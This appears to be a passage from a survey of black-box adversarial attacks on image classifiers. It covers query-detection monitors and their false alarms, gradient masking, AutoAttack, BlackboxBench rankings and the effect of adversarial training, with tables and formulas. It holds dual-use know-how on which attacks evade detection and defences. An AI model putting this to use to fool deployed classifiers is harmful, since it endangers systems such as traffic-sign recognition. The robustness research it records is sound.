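Such sensitivity causes false alarms when honest users send similar pictures. AdvQDet raises an alarm when the similarity between pictures reaches a threshold. The AdvQDet paper did not report a false alarm rate, so Ali and colleagues measured how often a German traffic sign triggered an alarm because it resembled a different kind of sign.

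| Sign | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 | 100% | 33.3% |
| Speed limit 30 | 90.7% | 31.8% |
| Speed limit 80 | 99.5% | 72.6% |
| Bump ahead | 76.7% | 40.0% |
| Turn right ahead | 68.1% | 6.7% |
| Pedestrian | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Stop | 16.4% | 0.5% |

Speed limit signs differ only in their digits, which explains the high false alarm rates. A falsely flagged sign receives the stored prediction for another sign, which can have serious consequences. Traffic signs are an unusually hard case, and a service for general photographs would probably see fewer false alarms.

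Monitoring queries also requires storage. AdvQDet estimates that 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes, or roughly a kilobyte per query, and the monitor has to search these stored queries for every new image. QPA clears its history every 24 hours to keep its graphs from growing without limit.

Adaptive attackers have also weakened the newer monitors, including AdvQDet, although Ali and colleagues restored part of AdvQDet's protection by adding random cropping. Monitoring also offers little protection against an attacker with good surrogate models. BASES needed an average of 2.9 queries per photograph on Google Cloud Vision, about as many as AdvQDet takes to raise its first alarm.

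## Which images and models resist score-guided attacks, 2020 to 2026

A score-guided attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because one exists and the search did not find it. Both failures lower the success rate equally, but only the first means that the model is robust. In the second case, an attack with a better search or a larger query budget could still succeed.

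### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Tests with white-box attacks have the same problem. Some defences make the gradient zero, random or misleading without removing the adversarial examples, so an attack that follows the gradient fails to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. A tiny change to a value of 0.42 has no effect because the result still rounds to 0.4, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But an attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 can raise the value to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5. Square Attack moves values by the full 0.05, so it would change the scores. NES would work poorly because its usual probes of about 0.001 would change fewer than 1% of the rounded values. An attacker who uses scores instead of gradients therefore still needs steps large enough to change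 the rounded values.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make it easier to detect defences that only appear robust. It combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks, all with fixed settings, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already argued that robustness tests need attacks built on different principles, because developers often use gradient-based attacks in adversarial training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its ImageNet ranking uses an L-infinity limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255.

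Djilani and colleagues describe an early case of gradient masking in the surrogate experiments of Papernot and colleagues. Adversarial training with small perturbations masked the gradient, but an attacker could get around this by doubling the perturbation. Training with larger perturbations made the model more robust. Doubling the perturbation would help almost any attack, however, so the JPEG defence that Uesato and colleagues tested is a clearer example. It blocked exact gradients but failed completely against SPSA.

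A white-box attacker can also run any score-guided search, so full access is never a disadvantage. If a score-guided attack beats a gradient-based one under the same limit, the gradient-based attack did not make full use of its access, and its result overstates the model's robustness. Normally the gradient-based attack does better, as Uesato and colleagues found on an adversarially trained network.

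Running several kinds of attack on one model helps separate the possible causes of failure. The gradient attack in this table has access to the model's original scores.

| Cause | Gradient attack | Score-guided attack | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial example within the limit | fails | fails | fails |
| Gradient masking | fails | can succeed | can succeed |
| Altered or coarse scores | succeeds | often fails | can succeed |
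| Too few queries | succeeds | fails | fails |

### The ranking in BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench covers 29 attacks that query the target model, 16 score-guided and 13 label-only, and 30 that rely on transfer alone. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each pairing one attack with one model and one setting. The main tests allowed an L-infinity change of 0.03 or an L2 change of 3, with 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. Targeted attacks aimed for the class in the middle of the model's ranking, which is harder to reach than the runner-up.

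Attacks that add a surrogate model performed best. MCG ranked first overall, and P-RGF, BASES and one other surrogate attack also reached high success rates with few queries. Square Attack did best among the random-search attacks. SignHunter did well among the methods that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation, although it flips signs without measuring a gradient.

This ranking does not depend much on which photographs they chose. They repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and the order of the attacks stayed the same. Results for single images varied widely, but averaging hides this. A success is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the standard deviation of a success rate over 1,000 independent images is at most

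$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A difference of ten points between two attacks is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of images, while a difference of one point easily could.

### Images that resist every attack

On some images, every attack failed or needed many queries. Zheng and colleagues sorted the photographs by query count and plotted ResNet-50's class regions around hard, medium and easy examples. The hard images lay far from any class boundary, while the easy ones lay close to several other classes, where the boundaries were fragmented.

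The plots are weak evidence for this, although it is what one would expect. Each shows a two-dimensional slice of a 150,528-dimensional space. In a random slice, a flat boundary at a distance of 1 would typically appear about $\sqrt{150{,}528/2}$, or 274, units away, because the slice almost never contains the shortest route to the boundary. Slices drawn through real photographs are not random, but they still leave out nearly all directions. The length of the shortest perturbation that a white-box attack can find would measure distance better, but Zheng and colleagues do not compare it with the query counts.

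In tests on ImageNet photographs resized to widths between 32 and 400 pixels, score-guided attacks succeeded less often on the smaller images. The proposed explanation is that removing dimensions can remove the shortest route to a decision boundary but can never create a shorter one. An L-infinity limit strengthens the effect, because the attacker may change every value by up to the same amount and a smaller image has fewer values to change. But a network also behaves differently on images of an unfamiliar size, which could account for part of the result.

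More dimensions therefore make a gradient harder to estimate, as the worst-case theory predicts, but they also give the attacker more ways to reach a boundary within the limit.

### Does architecture matter?

Zheng and colleagues compared five undefended ImageNet networks using the mean number of queries divided by the success rate, where a higher ratio means a harder target. For most attacks, the ratio was higher on ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception v3 was sometimes as hard to attack as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, including with the bandit method.

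The ratio is a crude measure because an attack that averages 300 queries and succeeds on 60% of images scores 500, the same as one that averages 500 queries and always succeeds. Zheng and colleagues plot the ratios without giving the numbers. They are also inconsistent about which ConvNeXt they attacked, naming the Tiny version in the text and the larger Small version in the list of models.

The networks differ in accuracy as well as architecture. Their accuracies on unmodified images are 74.2% for VGG-19, 76.1% for ResNet-50, 77.3% for Inception v3, 81.1% for ViT-B/16 and 83.6% for ConvNeXt-S, so the harder targets were also the more accurate classifiers. Images may lie further from the decision boundaries of a more accurate network, regardless of its architecture.

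Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to smoother boundaries. They again rely on two-dimensional plots, in which ResNet-50 and VGG-19 have many small class regions and the other three networks have larger, more continuous ones. The newer architectures still have adversarial examples. In a separate test with the same L-infinity limit of 0.03, white-box attacks worked as well on ConvNeXt and vision transformers as on the ResNet family. These networks belong in the last row of the table above because a score-guided attacker mainly needs more queries.

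### Perturbation limits and query budgets

The perturbation limit had a much larger effect than the choice of attack. With a limit of one brightness level out of 255, no score-guided attack in BlackboxBench succeeded on more than 31% of images. With a limit of 32 levels, NES reached 79% and every other attack reached 100%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that surrogates help at any perturbation limit, but their results at the tightest limit barely support this. MCG, which uses a surrogate, and Square Attack, which doesn't, both succeeded on 31% of images, and a 2019 attack that searches over signs in blocks succeeded on 27%. A surrogate can guide the search for an adversarial example, but it doesn't help if none exists within the limit.

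At the usual perturbation limit of 0.03, nearly all the score-guided attacks eventually reached a high success rate in untargeted tests on ResNet-50, and they differed mainly in how many queries they needed. A small query budget therefore stops only the slower attacks on an ordinary network, whereas a tight perturbation limit stops them all.

### Adversarial training as a defence against queries

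BlackboxBench also compares adversarial training with defences that act when a query arrives, using targeted attacks on ImageNet with up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training reduced the success rate but left the number of queries per successful attack about the same. When random noise was added to the input, attacks needed many more queries but succeeded almost as often. These results fit the idea that adversarial training removes adversarial examples while noise only makes them harder to find, although averages over successful attacks cannot prove it. The AAA defence also cut the success rate, but it does so by altering the scores.

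Djilani and colleagues tested this defence against a wider range of attacks in *RobustBlack*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and the RobustBench limit of 4 brightness levels, about half the limit in BlackboxBench. TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.6% against an adversarially trained one. For BASES, the rates were 81.1% and 2.8%. Square Attack reached 16.1% on the adversarially trained network. The paper's summary gives 79.0% for Square Attack on the ordinary network, but another passage gives the same figure for a test with a limit of 16 levels, so this baseline is uncertain.

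They then ran 14 black-box attacks on nine defended models from RobustBench. Ten relied on transfer alone. The other four were TREMBA, BASES, Square Attack and the label-only attack SignFlip. Square Attack and SignFlip were each given 1,000 queries. The table covers seven of the models. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training, and the other four also had extensive data augmentation and pre-training. The first column of figures is accuracy on all images, and the rest are success rates.

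| Model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
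| Swin-L | 59.6% | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Djilani and colleagues selected their models using an ImageNet ranking topped by Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Models that resisted AutoAttack also resisted the black-box attacks. To two decimal places, all seven models rank in the same order under AutoAttack and Square Attack, though the differences among the last four are too small to mean much. Some of this agreement is expected because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. But success rates also fell for SignFlip, which uses no scores, and for TREMBA, which relies heavily on surrogate models. These results suggest that the models resist attacks because their decisions are more robust rather than because their scores are less informative.

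Square Attack's success rate was 58% lower on Swin-L than on ResNet-18. By a rough estimate, most of this drop came from a 49% fall in the share of images on which AutoAttack could find any adversarial example. Square Attack also became somewhat less effective on those images, succeeding on about 41% of them for ResNet-18 and 33% for Swin-L.

Architecture made almost no difference to robustness when the training was the same. Square Attack's success rates on ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and Swin-L, a transformer, differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Among the small networks, larger ones were more robust, but doubling the parameters of ConvNeXt-B or Swin-B had little effect. This makes it more plausible that training explains much of the difference between the undefended networks in BlackboxBench.

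The one exception to this pattern was an ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one. It had the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine models, at 25.5%, but BASES succeeded on 4.8% of images, compared with 1.3% for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this is because the ordinary network resembles the ordinary surrogates that BASES uses.

Low success rates can also reflect poorly chosen attacks. Adding robust networks to BASES's surrogates raised its success rate against Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change cut the success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. Square Attack's settings may also have lowered its success rate. Its first squares covered 80% of the image, while its developers used 5% on ImageNet, and it had only a tenth of their query budget.

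At this perturbation limit, more computation helped the surrogate attacks only slightly, and far less than raising the limit did. Running TREMBA for four times as many iterations raised its success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 3.6% to 5.2%.

| TREMBA's target | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |
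| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 1.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% |

Other studies found adversarial training much less effective, partly because they allowed larger perturbations. For example, Yin and colleagues reported that Square Attack succeeded on more than 91% of images against two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or nearly 13 levels.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In the BlackboxBench list of models, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to between 43% and 64%, depending on the training method and the perturbations used. Accuracy fell less for the newer networks, by 7.8 points for ConvNeXt-B and 9.0 for Swin-B.

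### Larger margins, flatter scores or smoother boundaries

A model can resist small perturbations because its margins are large, because its scores change slowly, or because no class boundary bends close to the image. DeepFool's linear formula for the distance to a class boundary relates the first two. Let $M$ be the margin in logits at the original image and $\|g\|_1$ the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient $g$. The smallest L-infinity limit that allows a wrong label is then

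$$D = \frac{M}{\|g\|_1}.$$

Invented figures for three models show why flat scores alone mean little.

| Model | Margin $M$ | $\|g\|_1$ | Smallest limit $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 200 | 0.02 |
| B, with a quarter of A's gradient | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
| C, which is A with every logit divided by 4 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |

B and C have equally flat scores, but only B resists an attacker with a limit of 0.03. C makes exactly the same decisions as A. Dividing the logits shrinks every change in the margin, which may hide the attacker's progress if the interface rounds its scores. A search that only compares exact logit margins would still take the same path on A and C.

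The formula also suggests why Square Attack misses so many of the images that AutoAttack can change. Suppose the attacker moves every value up or down by the full $\epsilon$, and let $w$ be the share of $\|g\|_1$ that belongs to values moved in the right direction. The margin falls by $(2w-1)\,\epsilon\|g\|_1$, so the attack succeeds only if

$$w \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D}{\epsilon}\right).$$

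The attacker needs 55% if $D$ is a tenth of the limit, as it might be for an ordinary network, and 95% if $D$ is nine tenths of the limit. Random guessing already gives about 50%. Adversarial training raises $D$ above the limit for many images and probably leaves it just below the limit for many others, where a rough search no longer works. A score-guided attack can therefore become less effective even if the scores are as informative as before.

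The linear formula ignores how smooth the decision boundary is. A fragmented boundary can bring another class closer than $D$ predicts, so two images with the same margin and gradient may differ in how easily an attacker can change their labels. Djilani and colleagues say that adversarial training smooths the loss, and Zheng and colleagues say that complex networks have smoother boundaries, but neither group measured smoothness separately from margins and gradients. Djilani and colleagues also found that the gradients of robust targets agree more with those of robust surrogates. This explains why the choice of surrogate matters, but it doesn't explain why a search without a surrogate fails.

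The AutoAttack results show that adversarial training moves many images further from the nearest boundary. Larger margins, smaller gradients or smoother boundaries would explain the results equally well. For the undefended networks, even the greater distance is unproven, because white-box attacks succeed on all of them at the limit tested. ConvNeXt and ViT may have boundaries that are further away but still within that limit, or gradients that are harder to follow with the patterns score-guided attacks try.
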